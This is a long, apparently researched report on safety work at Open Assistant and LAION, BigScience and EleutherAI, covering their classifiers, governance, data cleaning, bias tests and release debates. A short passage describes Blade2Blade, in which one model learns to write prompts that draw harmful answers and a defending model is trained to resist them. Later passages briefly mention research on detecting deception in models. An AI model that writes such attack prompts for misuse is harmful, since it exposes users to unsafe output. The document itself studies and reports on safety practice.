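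Nguyen and colleagues noted that the models were in development and did not represent "the final safety system for LAION chatbots". This could mean somebody planned to compare the seven models and choose one. However, neither Together nor shahules786 gives an error rate on the model cards, and the announcement does not compare the models, so a developer who wanted to pick one had to test them all.

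The duplication probably wasted little effort. All the dated work in shahules786 (2023), *Safetybot-T5-base*, took place between 5 and 10 March, so even a completely redundant model might have taken only a few evenings. The lack of a comparison between the models was a bigger loss, since two similar models from different people are useful if someone finds out which makes fewer mistakes.

LAION tracked who was doing what, at least for datasets. The *Datasets* page of the project's documentation referred contributors to a spreadsheet of work in progress, with columns for each dataset's status, owner and issue. A collection of Reddit debates, for example, had the status "Need to run and convert" and an owner called KayJay. But the published list of safety models had only names, so a newcomer couldn't tell from it which models needed work.

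Development of the listed models also seems to have slowed quickly. People at Together last edited *GPT-JT-Moderation-6B* (2023) on 15 March, and a bot made the only later change that November. The Reddit confessions data arrived on 16 March, too late to be used in the documented versions of Together's model and Safetybot unless the volunteers had shared it privately beforehand.

### A safety service with its own switch

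Some of the volunteers' work went into Blade2Blade, a software package from a group that called itself the LAION-AI Safety Team. According to LAION's *Blade2Blade*, one model learns to write prompts that draw harmful responses from another, and developers then train the second model to resist them. The defending model labels prompts and writes rules of thumb, much like Safetybot. The package's example loads a defending model by shahules786, and SummerSigh's account holds a copy of the repository. The two volunteers may therefore have eventually worked together, although anyone can copy a public repository.

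Open Assistant opened its chat to the public on 15 April 2023, with a 30-billion-parameter model, before this work was in place. Stanley wrote that day that the chat interface "will soon use blade2blade to mitigate harms". The model was trained on moderated conversations, which would have helped, but a classifier can catch harmful answers that training fails to prevent.

The safety service was an optional part of the software for running the chat. LAION's developer guide lists the parts as containers, packaged programs that run separately. Developers start them in groups called profiles. The standard "inference" profile, for running the assistant, starts four containers: two for storing data, a server, and a worker that runs the model. The safety service is in a fifth container with its own profile, "inference-safety".

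A developer could combine the profiles but had to know to ask for the safety profile. Open Assistant suggested the "inference" profile to people who wanted to run the chatbot themselves in its README, the front page of the code repository, and didn't mention the safety profile there. Anyone who followed that advice literally would have had a working chatbot without the safety service.

This doesn't show what the public website ran, because its operators could have started both profiles or used different settings. There were also sensible reasons to keep the service separate. A developer fixing the chat window doesn't need a second model taking up memory, and Nguyen and colleagues wanted operators to choose their own safeguards. But people often keep default settings, which in this case left the safety service off.

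Within a few weeks of the release, the software could at least report when a safeguard had stepped in. LAION's *Releases*, the project's notes on each new version, include a change by Stanley that makes the worker report a "safety intervention" to the rest of the system. The version probably dates from around the start of May, because its latest changes are numbered just below an issue from 3 May. Stanley's change has a much lower number, 2505, so it had probably been waiting for about three weeks. The notes don't show whether anyone had switched on the service on the public site.

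The same notes also include two smaller safety features that didn't require an agreement about ethics or a comparison of seven models. A contributor called Quarks-1 added a warning beside the chat window that the model could make things up, and Stanley added support for users who didn't want the project to use their data.

The public service most likely used shahules786's *blade2blade-t5-base*. Stanley had named the Blade2Blade package, and the package's example uses that model, but neither Stanley nor the developer guide names a model. If this inference is right, the project relied on a classifier with a single listed contributor.

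Developers last changed the "safety" folder in the code repository in about June 2023, but they were still changing the folder for running the assistant about three months later. The safety code was a small program and may have been finished, or nobody may have been maintaining it.

### Failure or completion?

By the autumn of 2023, people outside the core team were wondering whether the project was still active. In issue 3713, *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, JuliaBonita complained that the founders had promised a revolution and then gone silent. The issue appears between ones from 17 September and 28 October in LAION's *Issues*, the project's list of open issues.

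JuliaBonita blamed poor leadership, arguing that every project runs into money trouble but supporters will help if leaders are honest about it and offer a realistic plan. Silence, in this view, leads people to suspect that a big company has bought the project or that it was a scam, and makes them less willing to help the next one. JuliaBonita wanted the team to rebuild Open Assistant to run across many people's computers, so that no single sponsor could end it.

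A volunteer called andrewm4894 thought the truth was "probably much more boring": funding was hard to find, and people were busy with their jobs. The volunteer agreed that communication had been poor but pointed out that Yannic Kilcher had posted an announcement on Discord on 28 September. JuliaBonita replied that probably less than 1% of the people who cared about Open Assistant were on Discord. That number is a guess, but the complaint was fair, because someone who followed the project through its website or issue tracker could easily have missed the announcement.

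A team member then answered JuliaBonita directly, saying that all the founders had other obligations and that there was a "lack of qualified volunteers who wanted to contribute or continue managing the project". The team member added that anyone who wanted to revive it was welcome to get in touch.

Kilcher gave a more positive account in a video on 24 October. As Willison summarised it, the team "declared victory" because other developers were using its dataset, but could no longer justify the work of running the infrastructure and the moderation teams. Open Assistant described the project as "completed" and "now finished" in its README, and LAION called it "concluded" in its documentation. The team's last release was oasst2, a second version of the conversations, which LAION described as the final dataset.

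Which account is right depends on what the project was for. The team had set out to collect and publish conversations written by volunteers, and did so twice. But the README announcing the project's completion still included the team's promise of "the assistant of the future", one that could use other software, look things up and run on an ordinary person's computer. The team had published assistants but stopped well short of this goal, so "completed" is a fair description of the dataset but overstates what was done on the rest of the project.

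The two sides also disagreed about the cause. JuliaBonita thought that better leadership would have attracted resources, while the team thought it had run out of people. Both explanations could be true, because volunteers can't step in for founders who don't tell them that help is needed. Nobody appears to have revived the project after the offer to hand it over, which fits the team's account, but the offer was made in a reply deep in an argument on GitHub, which was a poor place to recruit new managers.

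JuliaBonita complained about openness and leadership and didn't mention unfinished safety work. But the closure did affect safety, because the models and datasets remained available to download while the project stopped paying for the service that could have put a classifier in front of the models. The team never publicly identified the "final safety system" it had anticipated in its March note.

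The completion notice makes it harder to tell which tasks volunteers had dropped. It records a decision to stop the whole project, so it covers whatever people were still working on that October. Activity on the ethics test had apparently stopped months earlier. Someone who read only the notice couldn't tell whether the team had finished a task or forgotten it.

### Reports after the end

The tracker stayed open after the team left. In June 2024 it still contained bug reports from the summer of 2023 and a question from that September about which data the team had used to train one of its reward models.

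LAION's *Pull requests* shows that finished contributions were also still open in May 2024. One was a Persian translation of the Open Assistant dataset, submitted on 5 August 2023. Others were automatically proposed updates to outside software that the website used.

In 2024, probably that summer, a user called pwntester opened an issue titled "Security Vulnerability". Ecosyste.ms' *LAION-AI/Open-Assistant issues and pull requests*, an automated copy of the tracker's data, shows it still open with no comments after 14 days. Someone may have replied later or dealt with the problem privately. The repository was last changed around the same time, on 17 August 2024, conceivably in response to the issue.

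A flaw in a website's code is a different problem from a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, but reports of either would have gone to the same tracker. The title doesn't show how serious this flaw was. Anyone still running the code would have depended on a maintainer to read the report and publish a fix.

The project continued to look open to newcomers. On 1 July 2026, almost three years after Kilcher's video, Good First Issue still listed eleven Open Assistant tasks for beginners. One of them, a request from May 2023 to improve the page where volunteers ranked answers, was marked "No assignee yet".

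## BigScience: working groups and a licence for BLOOM

BigScience's founders set up groups for ethics, law, privacy and bias, with named people in charge, well before they had a finished model to test. In Open Assistant, by contrast, volunteers mostly found their own safety tasks, and when a task stalled it was often unclear who was responsible for it.

The project grew out of talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the two organisations behind the Jean Zay supercomputer. According to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' own history, the founders worried that companies trained most large language models in private, without oversight from other researchers or from the people the models were most likely to harm. Their request for computing time emphasised openness, inclusion and responsibility.

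BigScience began with a launch event in May 2021, held its closing workshop on 27 May 2022 and released BLOOM in early July. More than 1,200 people registered. The ten original working groups grew to thirty because participants could propose new ones. Most respondents to an exit survey had joined as volunteers, but Hugging Face provided two programme managers, one of them full time. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that training the model took three and a half months on 384 specialised chips.

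### Who was in charge of what

Outsiders can't read BigScience's Slack, but many of its working documents were open to anyone with a link. One is its register of working groups, which describes each group's task and usually names its chairs. In it, BigScience invited researchers and people with relevant professional expertise, a narrower group than Open Assistant invited, and warned beginners that the project had no mentoring programme.

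Chairs coordinated their group and reported to the others. If nobody in the group was active, the chairs had to produce a "bare-bone version of the task" themselves. In principle, then, a task couldn't disappear just because volunteers lost interest. Seven groups had safety work in their remits:

| Group | Chairs | Safety work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal and Ethical Scholarship | Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, Giada Pistilli, Somaieh Nikpoor, David Lansky | Study the legal questions that the data raised |
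| Data Governance | Yacine Jernite, Margaret Mitchell, Huu Nguyen | Protect the rights of the people whose text was in the data |
| Privacy | Anima Shukla, Suhas Pai, Huu Nguyen, Hessie Jones, Jenny Chim | Research privacy and remove personal data before training |
| Data Tooling | Albert Villanova, Sampo Pyysalo, Filip Ginter, Colin Raffel | Build software to process the data, including personal data detectors |
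| Bias, Fairness, and Social Impact | Aurélie Névéol | Choose standard tests for biases and risks |
| Sharing and Accessibility | Thomas Wolf, Valentin Danchev, Danish Contractor, Aaron Gokaslan | Write the policies for releasing the model |
| Social Impact Across Groups | Karën Fort, Michael McKenna, Margot Mieskes | Connect the other groups' work on social questions |

The last of these was a "meta-group". Every working group was responsible for the social effects of its own decisions, and the meta-group was supposed to spot what they had in common, share skills between them and propose general guidelines. It was mostly a place to raise questions. The register lists 31 members but leaves the fields for the group's documents and current status blank, and Akiki and colleagues credit it with no particular result. It may have done useful work without producing a document, but participants in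 the exit survey rated communication between groups much lower than communication within them. The meta-group and the regular meetings of all the chairs evidently didn't solve this problem.

A name in the register was only a statement of interest. The privacy group's list has more than 50 names, and one person signed up for more than 20 groups.

### Overlaps and delays

The register assigned work on personal data to two groups. The privacy group was to clean "the final data used to train the final BigScience model", while Data Tooling was to build tools for finding and removing personal data. The register contains no plan for the privacy group to use Data Tooling's tools. Three of the privacy group's five chairs also joined Data Tooling.

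Responsibility for the rules on releasing BLOOM overlapped in a similar way. The Sharing and Accessibility group was responsible for an "ethical framework" for the model, which is hard to separate from the work of the legal and ethical scholarship group. All four chairs of the legal group joined the sharing group, and two of the sharing group's chairs joined the legal one. This probably helped them produce one licence instead of two competing sets of rules. Two groups were also concerned with bias, since the interpretability group, which built tools for looking inside models, wanted to help identify and reduce it.

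Delays were harder to avoid, because many of the tasks depended on each other. Akiki and colleagues give the data as an example. Ideally, one group would decide how to govern the data before a second looked for sources. A third would then prepare the text, and an analysis of the result would feed back into the governance rules. But BigScience had the supercomputer for a limited time, so the groups did as much as they could in parallel, "with more or less success depending on the aspects".

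BigScience's data governance group designed an international organisation in which the owners of texts, the institutions storing them and other parties would agree on what developers could use them for. The group could not fully set up the organisation before training started, but the design still influenced the corpus. BigScience asked some providers, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, for explicit permission, and kept the sources separate until late in the process so that it could treat each one according to its own terms.

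### The ethical charter

The charter was meant to give participants a shared set of values and to guide the project's other documents, such as the licence. Before listing any values, the drafters had to decide how to handle disagreement among people from dozens of countries. They chose value pluralism, which lets people rank values differently as long as they don't dismiss any as unimportant, and combined it with the Confucian idea of harmony.

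Open Assistant's ethics test had stalled over whose values to use, and BigScience avoided that dispute by not ranking its values. Its task was also easier, because it could endorse both caution and freedom in a charter, whereas a volunteer grading a chatbot's answer has to decide whether a warning about drugs matters more than the user's freedom.

Drafting alternated between written comments and meetings every other week. Akiki and colleagues found it hard to interest people until there was a first draft to argue about. Experts in ethics and law revised the text at the end, and participants adopted it through a questionnaire, which reached people who had no time for the discussions but left less room to debate individual points. Akiki and colleagues don't report how many people answered or how they voted.

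In the finished charter, BigScience commits itself to inclusivity, openness and responsibility, among other values. The charter distinguishes values that matter in themselves, such as inclusivity, from values that help achieve them and can change over time. Working across disciplines, for example, is a means to inclusivity. Members who disagree with a value may object "at appropriate times and places". Contributors are accountable for following the charter, both individually and as a group, but it names nobody to decide whether a contributor has broken it.

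BigScience drew on the charter when it chose the licence's restrictions, and it required people who wanted access to the released part of the training corpus to commit to the charter first. The charter's promise of a "management framework" for overseeing how people use BigScience's models and data, "e.g. through working groups", was less secure, because most of the organised work ended in May 2022, before BLOOM was released.

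### Removing personal data

BLOOM's training corpus, ROOTS, contains 1.6 terabytes of text from 498 datasets. According to *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023), participants chose and documented the sources of 62% of the text. The other 38% came from OSCAR, an existing collection of web pages, which BigScience added partly because it didn't have enough chosen text to make full use of its computing time.

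BigScience removed personal data only from the OSCAR part. The software used regular expressions, which are rules describing patterns of characters. An email address, for example, has some characters, an @ sign and a domain name. The rules covered four types of data:

- email addresses
- social media usernames
- IP addresses, which identify devices on the internet
- "keys", a broad category that included phone numbers and credit card numbers

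Names and postal addresses weren't on the list. They are much harder to catch with this method, since a name has no fixed pattern and many names are also ordinary words.

Le Scao and colleagues explain that the team used the rules on the web crawl because it seemed to carry the highest privacy risk. The team accepted that the rules sometimes deleted harmless text, since a rule for phone numbers, for example, could match a product code. The explanation implies that the team was less willing to accept such mistakes in sources that participants had picked by hand.

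The trade-off is reasonable, but the chosen part, about one terabyte, still contained personal data. It included code from GitHub and pages from websites that participants had suggested. BigScience took those pages from Common Crawl, the web archive that OSCAR is also based on. A phone number on a suggested website could therefore stay in the training data, although the software would have deleted the same number from an OSCAR page. Laurençon and colleagues also noticed that some forum texts included the writers' usernames.

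Two other steps probably reduced the risk. BigScience removed long repeated passages from OSCAR, on average about 22% of the data, and models are less likely to memorise text they see only once. It also limited access to the corpus. When Le Scao and colleagues wrote their paper, BigScience was distributing 223 of the 498 datasets and withholding the rest, partly for privacy reasons. But BLOOM had trained on all 498, so restricting access did not remove anything the model had memorised.

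The privacy group set out to clean all of the final data, but BigScience delivered something narrower. The task doesn't count as dropped, because the project used the software and published its reason for not going further. The developers also left room for more work by reserving 200 unused slots in BLOOM's vocabulary for purposes such as replacing private information with placeholders.

### Testing BLOOM for bias

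The bias group's job was to standardise tests of models' "biases and risks", focusing on their real-world effects on people. The main bias result in the BLOOM paper comes from a test with CrowS-Pairs, a dataset of paired sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "Women can't drive", which is a stereotype, and "Men can't drive", which is not. The version for BLOOM combined a revised English dataset with a French one that Névéol, the group's chair, had helped create. It included 200 new pairs based on stereotypes that French speakers had contributed.

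Researchers originally used CrowS-Pairs on models that fill in missing words, comparing the probabilities a model assigned to the two sentences in each pair. Le Scao and colleagues instead prompted BLOOM to choose the more likely or realistic sentence. A model with no systematic preference would score 50%. Higher scores presumably mean that the model favoured the stereotypes.

| Type of stereotype | Sentence pairs | English (%) | French (%) |
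| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Religion | 115 | 53.82 | 53.01 |
| Socioeconomic status | 196 | 51.05 | 52.22 |
| Gender | 321 | 51.17 | 51.24 |
| Ethnicity or colour | 460 | 50.05 | 50.48 |
| Nationality | 253 | 49.25 | 48.49 |
| Physical appearance | 72 | 48.20 | 49.67 |
| All, including four other types | 1,677 | 49.78 | 50.61 |

Both overall scores differ from 50% by a tiny but statistically significant amount. Le Scao and colleagues conclude that the results suggest "a limited presence of bias".

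I̶n̶deed, a score near 50% has a less flattering explanation too.

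## EleutherAI, 2020 to 2022: alignment discussion beside model releases

BigScience gave most of its safety tasks to working groups with named chairs. EleutherAI, which was about ten months older, had no such groups, although its members talked a great deal about how AI could go wrong. Phang and colleagues write that EleutherAI was more involved in AI safety than BigScience or LAION. They credit BigScience with its licence and LAION with a detector for sexual images, but saw little interest in alignment or catastrophic risks at either project.

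EleutherAI's founders also promised that the group would do safety research itself. In its first two years, it released a large dataset and four language models but finished little alignment research.

### From a chat message to GPT-NeoX-20B

EleutherAI grew out of a conversation on somebody else's Discord server. According to EleutherAI's history of its first year, someone there read a paper that seemed to bring very large models almost within reach and posted a message about it. Another person replied, "this but unironically". Connor Leahy still had access to many of Google's TPUs, chips built for training neural networks, from an earlier project with GPT-2. The group flooded the server's channels with messages, then set up its own server in July 2020, at the height of the pandemic. They didn't expect to get very far. EleutherAI lists Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao as its founders.

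OpenAI hadn't released the text it trained GPT-3 on, so volunteers spent months assembling their own collection, which they called the Pile. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes it as mostly English text from web pages, books, scientific papers, code and other sources.

| Release | Date | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Pile | 1 January 2021 | 825 GiB of text from 22 sources |
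| GPT-Neo | 21 March 2021 | Two models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters |
| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | 6 billion parameters |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 9 February 2022 | 20 billion parameters |

The release dates owed a lot to chance. Members thought of the GPT-Neo models as practice for something much bigger, and left them in storage for months because they were busy with problems in the code. They trained GPT-J on spare TPUs while they waited for GPUs from CoreWeave during a global chip shortage. CoreWeave eventually supplied the 96 GPUs for GPT-NeoX-20B. The model was then the largest of its type that anyone could download, according to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022).

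Projects at EleutherAI usually began when somebody read a new paper or had a question left over from earlier work. In early January 2021, for example, two members started to reproduce AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Their channel drew biologists and chemists as well as programmers, and by June the biology group was large enough to move to its own server. Nobody had to approve a project before it started, and members usually asked for a share of the group's computing power only once it was under way.

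### The case for releasing models

Leahy gave VentureBeat a short version of the group's argument in early 2021. Convincing machine-written text would get cheaper whether or not EleutherAI released a model, so the group could do the most good by letting academics and others with little money study one. It would also do "our own brand of safety-focused research". By July, as InfoQ (2021) reported, Leahy had answered concerns about misuse in a longer post on the group's blog, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*

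In that post, EleutherAI argued that some safety research requires direct access to a large model instead of a service that returns its answers. Researchers need to examine a model's parameters to learn how it works inside, and some abilities, such as picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, appear only in large models. GPT-3 had been around for about a year without causing a disaster, so the group was confident that models of that size were not "world-endingly dangerous". It wanted researchers to study them before anyone built one that was that dangerous.

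EleutherAI also claimed in the post that keeping models private would achieve very little. It said OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, because the paper showed that anyone with enough money could get similar results by scaling up a known design. The post doesn't explain where the percentage comes from. EleutherAI argued that withholding models wouldn't stop disinformation either, since troll farms were already cheap. It compared language models to Photoshop, which people had learned to live with.

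The group wouldn't release a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. Such a model would be 50,000 times the size of GPT-NeoX-20B, so the limit never applied, and the post gave no rule for sizes in between.

### The objection that releases speed up AI

Many people who feared the same catastrophes thought EleutherAI was making them more likely. If nobody knows how to align a very capable AI system, anything that helps developers build one sooner leaves less time to learn how. Nora Belrose, a researcher who joined the group later, described this view as common among people concerned with alignment, though she disagreed with it.

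Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their dataset, the Pile, might speed up AI development. They replied that halting a technology is extremely difficult, and that people can solve alignment only by building systems, testing them and learning from failures, hopefully small ones. The need for experiments is a real argument for having models to study, but the difficulty of halting AI development is a weaker one, because a group can choose not to speed up development even if nobody can stop it.

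Black and colleagues gave a better answer a year later. They argued that the companies pushing hardest to build more capable models would learn little from GPT-NeoX-20B because they already had stronger models. The most important knowledge, that scaling worked at all, was already public. The release would therefore mostly help people with less money and equipment. Black and colleagues stressed that this argument depended on the circumstances and that other developers should think carefully before releasing anything.

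This covers the leading companies but not the ones just behind them. Black and colleagues list Jurassic-1, a commercial model from AI21 Labs, among the powerful models that only large organisations could use. Its developers told Black and colleagues privately that they had trained it on the Pile. Volunteers had assembled the Pile to loosen companies' hold on language models, but AI21 used it to build another private one. AI21 could presumably have collected its own text, so the Pile may have saved it only some time and money, but the critics were worried about saving developers time.

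Phang and colleagues complain that better-funded labs could take an idea from EleutherAI's server and carry it out faster. They treat this as a problem of credit, but the volunteers' open discussion may also have sped up the industry when the ideas made models more capable.

The two sides also disagreed about what companies gained by offering models only through an online service. EleutherAI thought this practice had many of the hallmarks of "security theatre". However, a company can cut off a customer who misuses its service, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

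It is hard to tell how much safety research the releases made possible. Black and colleagues cite seven works that earlier public models had enabled, but at least one, a 2020 essay on the intermediate calculations of GPT-2-style models, came out before EleutherAI had released any model. The list is therefore better evidence that open models in general helped safety research than that EleutherAI's did. Black and colleagues also offered copies of GPT-NeoX-20B saved throughout its training, hoping that safety researchers would use them to study how models develop. About a year later, EleutherAI reported in a history of its second period that it had received "zero serious requests" for them.

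EleutherAI was right that others would release large models. GPT-NeoX-20B had been the largest freely available model, but by the end of 2022 it was tied with two others for sixth largest, and the largest was as big as GPT-3. EleutherAI's example may have encouraged some of these releases.

### Safety review before a release

Phang and colleagues write that the group gave "serious consideration" to its major releases. For GPT-NeoX-20B, the public evidence of this is a careful argument for releasing the model, with much less evidence of a review that could have blocked the release.

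EleutherAI announced an agreement with CoreWeave on 2 January 2021, long before the model existed, in which it promised to publish the model's parameters. The group had planned to publish them anyway, but holding the model back would now have meant breaking a promise to its sponsor. On 2 February 2022 it announced that the model was finished, made it available through an online service, and committed to releasing the parameters a week later. Members spent that week in "a mad dash of writing, benchmarking, and analysis".

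The paper credits Gao, Leahy, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell with its discussion of alignment. It also thanks five outsiders for reading drafts, including the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, but doesn't report what they advised or whether they read the drafts before the release. The appendix on risks was evidently written in a hurry, since a sentence about the model's effect on capabilities research breaks off halfway. Black and colleagues tested the model on language tasks, mathematics and factual knowledge, but report no test for bias or harmful answers.

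EleutherAI documented most of the troubling content in the Pile instead of removing it, because what counts as unsuitable depends on what a developer wants to build. It estimated how much profanity each source contained and counted which words tended to appear near terms for gender, religion and race. The four words most strongly associated with phrases such as "black man" were "unarmed", "civil", "criminal" and "scary". EleutherAI also reported that five of the 22 sources had been collected without the writers' consent and without complying with the websites' terms.

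Gao and colleagues promised a datasheet and a data statement, both standard ways to describe a dataset's origins and limits. Biderman, Bicheno and Gao published *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) about a year after the dataset. By then, EleutherAI had released GPT-Neo and GPT-J and nearly finished training GPT-NeoX-20B. The GPT-NeoX paper cites the datasheet but no data statement, and it's unclear whether anyone finished one.

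Leahy later said that EleutherAI members had discovered at least two ways to make models more capable and kept them secret for a time. One was chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. But keeping a discovery secret depended on whoever made it recognizing the danger before posting it in a public channel. Phang and colleagues admit that they couldn't check every conversation as they checked releases, and relied on "community norms" to keep people from sharing dangerous ideas.

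### Talking, teaching and research

Alignment discussion began in one channel on the server. In a post about its alignment work, EleutherAI recalls that many core members considered the subject important but spent most of their time on other projects. As they took it more seriously, the channel grew into "a whole host of channels" on different parts of the problem.

The discussions ranged from how to interpret neural networks to infinite ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes when the amount of good or harm is unlimited. EleutherAI preserved one contribution by a member called AI_WAIFU about an AI agent that tries to maximize the number of "catgirls". If some possible universes contain infinitely many, the agent's sums have no definite value and it can't choose a best action. AI_WAIFU proposed rescaling the scores within each universe so that the best available plan there gets 1 and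 the worst gets 0. The agent would then still take into account universes where only a few catgirls were possible. The idea was interesting, but AI_WAIFU admitted to having proved nothing, and someone would have had to work it out and write it up before other researchers could rely on it.

By July 2021 members had published *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling* on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers. EleutherAI called the post its first contribution to the field. More blog posts followed, mostly drawn from conversations on the server. Several members also won prizes or honourable mentions in a contest on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting information that a model holds even when its answers leave it out.

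Teaching was probably the group's biggest success in alignment, and EleutherAI called its reading groups the most notable success of the period. One, based on a course by the alignment researcher Richard Ngo, introduced newcomers to the field. Another, on interpretability, invited researchers to present their new papers. The evidence for the groups' effect is mostly anecdotal. Shivanshu Purohit, an engineer who helped build GPT-NeoX and later helped run EleutherAI, wrote that the server got him to focus on AI safety for the first time.

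Finished experiments were much rarer. In 2021, Gao, McDonell, Reynolds and Stella Biderman published a "preliminary exploration" of whether language models could solve problems by splitting them into smaller steps. Black and colleagues proposed five directions for future alignment research, such as using language models to judge other AI systems. In late 2022, Phang and colleagues still described the group's interpretability research as unpublished. EleutherAI counted 28 papers by its members over roughly 18 months, and the five it highlighted were about a language model, image generation, instruction-following, protein structure and the group's own way of working.

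Early in 2022, Igor Ostrovsky, Biderman and a researcher known as nostalgebraist developed the Tuned Lens, an interpretability tool for reading a model's provisional predictions before it finishes computing. Ostrovsky then started a company, the others were busy, and the work "languished" until Belrose took it over. She was supposed to finish the original idea, but it grew into several projects, including one on detecting signs of deception.

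### Volunteers who didn't deliver

Phang and colleagues report that this kind of stall was common. Volunteers joined a project with enthusiasm and gradually did less. Some never delivered the work they had taken on, or delivered it so late that they held up everyone else. They thought EleutherAI had been lucky to have some highly motivated members and projects famous enough to attract help.

Routine chores were a particular problem. While training GPT-NeoX-20B, members realised they hadn't set aside enough disk space for all the saved copies of the model. They decided to move the files by hand from time to time, forgot more than once, and the training crashed. Leahy concluded that people won't do boring work unless somebody pays them.

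That can't be the whole explanation, because volunteers did plenty of boring work on the Pile. Laurence Golding, a web developer who found the server through Reddit, spent a month collecting and processing text. But in 2020 many people were stuck at home, and the project was new and exciting. By 2022, members had jobs to go to, some of them in AI. Biderman pointed out that EleutherAI was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free. The group eventually called it "unsustainable" for most contributors to do cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour week.

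### The founders leave

Leahy and Black founded Conjecture, an alignment research company that launched in March 2022. Gao joined OpenAI to continue his alignment research. Leahy wrote that AI was advancing fast, that the alignment problem was far from solved, and that he was "now needed elsewhere". He wanted a more structured organisation that could stop its staff from sharing dangerous information, which an open server could not do.

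People who worked on other things left too. Ben Wang, who had led the work on GPT-J, joined OpenAI to do language model research, and Stability AI hired most of the members with experience in image generation. The group was quiet for so long after GPT-NeoX-20B that members sometimes wondered whether EleutherAI had ended. EleutherAI blamed a vicious circle in which people left for places with more activity, which made the group even less active.

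The founders' departure mostly moved alignment work elsewhere, and probably helped the field as a whole, because people who had worked on the problem in their spare time could now do it full time, with colleagues. Conjecture grew from eight people to 18 full-time staff in about a year, though it's unclear how many came from EleutherAI. The founders also credited the volunteer group with giving them skills and friends they needed for what they did next.

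EleutherAI admitted that the departure of so many alignment researchers left it "not in a good position" to do alignment research apart from interpretability. Newcomers lost some of their most experienced teachers and could no longer watch them work in a public channel. The discussions and reading groups continued, with Gao still taking part, and Leahy later joined the board. The Pile, the models and the software also remained available and were useful to new researchers, but they couldn't replace someone who could say which experiments were worth doing. Biderman spent the summer of 2022 planning how to bring people back, and in early 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit institute with paid staff.

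### What became of CarperAI

Louis Castricato had been studying how models learn people's preferences and felt limited by a single Discord channel. OpenAI had shown that training on human feedback (RLHF) could turn a language model into a useful assistant, but nobody was building an open equivalent. Castricato left and, in the spring of 2022, set out to create CarperAI to build one. About eight months later, it had 13 full-time staff and more than 40 volunteers.

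Late in 2022, CarperAI announced that it would release an open language model trained with RLHF, hoping to reduce misinformation, bias and offensive answers and to make models more useful. It cited OpenAI's finding that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from one a hundred times larger. This is a good reason to share the method, but also a reason for critics of open releases to worry, because the same training can make a model both safer and much more capable.

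The promised model was to have 70 billion parameters, according to Habib in *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT*. EleutherAI would train it with a start-up called Multi. Scale AI and Humanloop would help collect people's feedback, and Hugging Face would host the model. CarperAI doesn't appear to have released it. The announcement described CarperAI as a lab within EleutherAI, while Habib called it "a Stability AI company", so its partners had different ideas of whom it belonged to. That may have made it harder for outsiders to know whom to ask about the model.

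CarperAI released trlX, a library that other developers could use to train their own models with RLHF. It offered two training methods and, according to its documentation, could handle models with more than 20 billion parameters. Developers then stopped maintaining it. In March 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed 98 open issues and a last code change on 8 January 2024. In July 2026, Good First Issue's *Repository Issues* listed the same date for the last change, and an unassigned feature request from February 2023.

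CarperAI doesn't seem to have announced that it was closing, but its founder, Louis Castricato, moved on. In 2024, Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF* treated CarperAI as part of his past. That October, he and Biderman helped write *RLHF and RLAIF in GPT-NeoX* (Mahan, Anthony and colleagues, 2024), a post which announced that developers could now do this kind of training with EleutherAI's own software. The library that CarperAI had built could still be downloaded, but no one was maintaining it.

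## EleutherAI since 2023: safety research with paid staff

In 2022, while CarperAI was hiring full-time staff, EleutherAI still relied mostly on work people did in their evenings and weekends. In early 2023, its remaining leaders turned it into a non-profit research institute. EleutherAI announced that more than twenty regular contributors were now working full time on research and that the Discord server would stay open to anyone who wanted to listen in or comment.

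Stella Biderman became executive director, Shivanshu Purohit head of engineering and Curtis Huebner head of alignment. Huebner had already been a member under the name AI_WAIFU. The board included Connor Leahy and Colin Raffel, who had helped chair BigScience's data tooling group.

Biderman told The NonProfit Times that the institute could employ people full time, so it could take on longer projects than volunteers could. Purohit added that as a nonprofit it could take money from Hugging Face and Stability AI. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists both among the first funders, along with the cloud companies CoreWeave and Lambda, the design company Canva, and Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, later recommended a three-year, $2.6 million grant for EleutherAI's interpretability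 work.

People kept leaving after EleutherAI began paying salaries. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hired away some of Biderman's employees at three or four times their pay. EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff. That looks like a decline from the more than twenty in the 2023 announcement, although it's unclear from the announcement whether EleutherAI was paying all of them. Neither Huebner nor Purohit appears on EleutherAI's *Staff* page in December 2026, and nobody listed there has the title of head of alignment.

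### The alignment agenda of 2023

On 3 May 2023 Huebner published a plan for the institute's alignment research. Huebner thought the field was too young to commit to one grand strategy, because researchers kept finding fundamental problems in approaches that had looked promising. EleutherAI would instead choose projects that its volunteers and partners were keen on and that others were neglecting or would do less well. It would also check that each project, even one meant purely to help with alignment, didn't increase the overall risk of an AI catastrophe, but Huebner didn't name anyone to do the checking.

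The plan covered several directions, and their results vary a great deal:

| Direction | What came of it | Last sign of activity | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minetest sandbox | A working game environment and one simple agent | July 2023 | Software delivered, alignment experiments dropped |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | A paper with test models, an unsuccessful follow-up and a software library | Library published October 2025; code updated April 2026 | Paper finished, library moved to another group |
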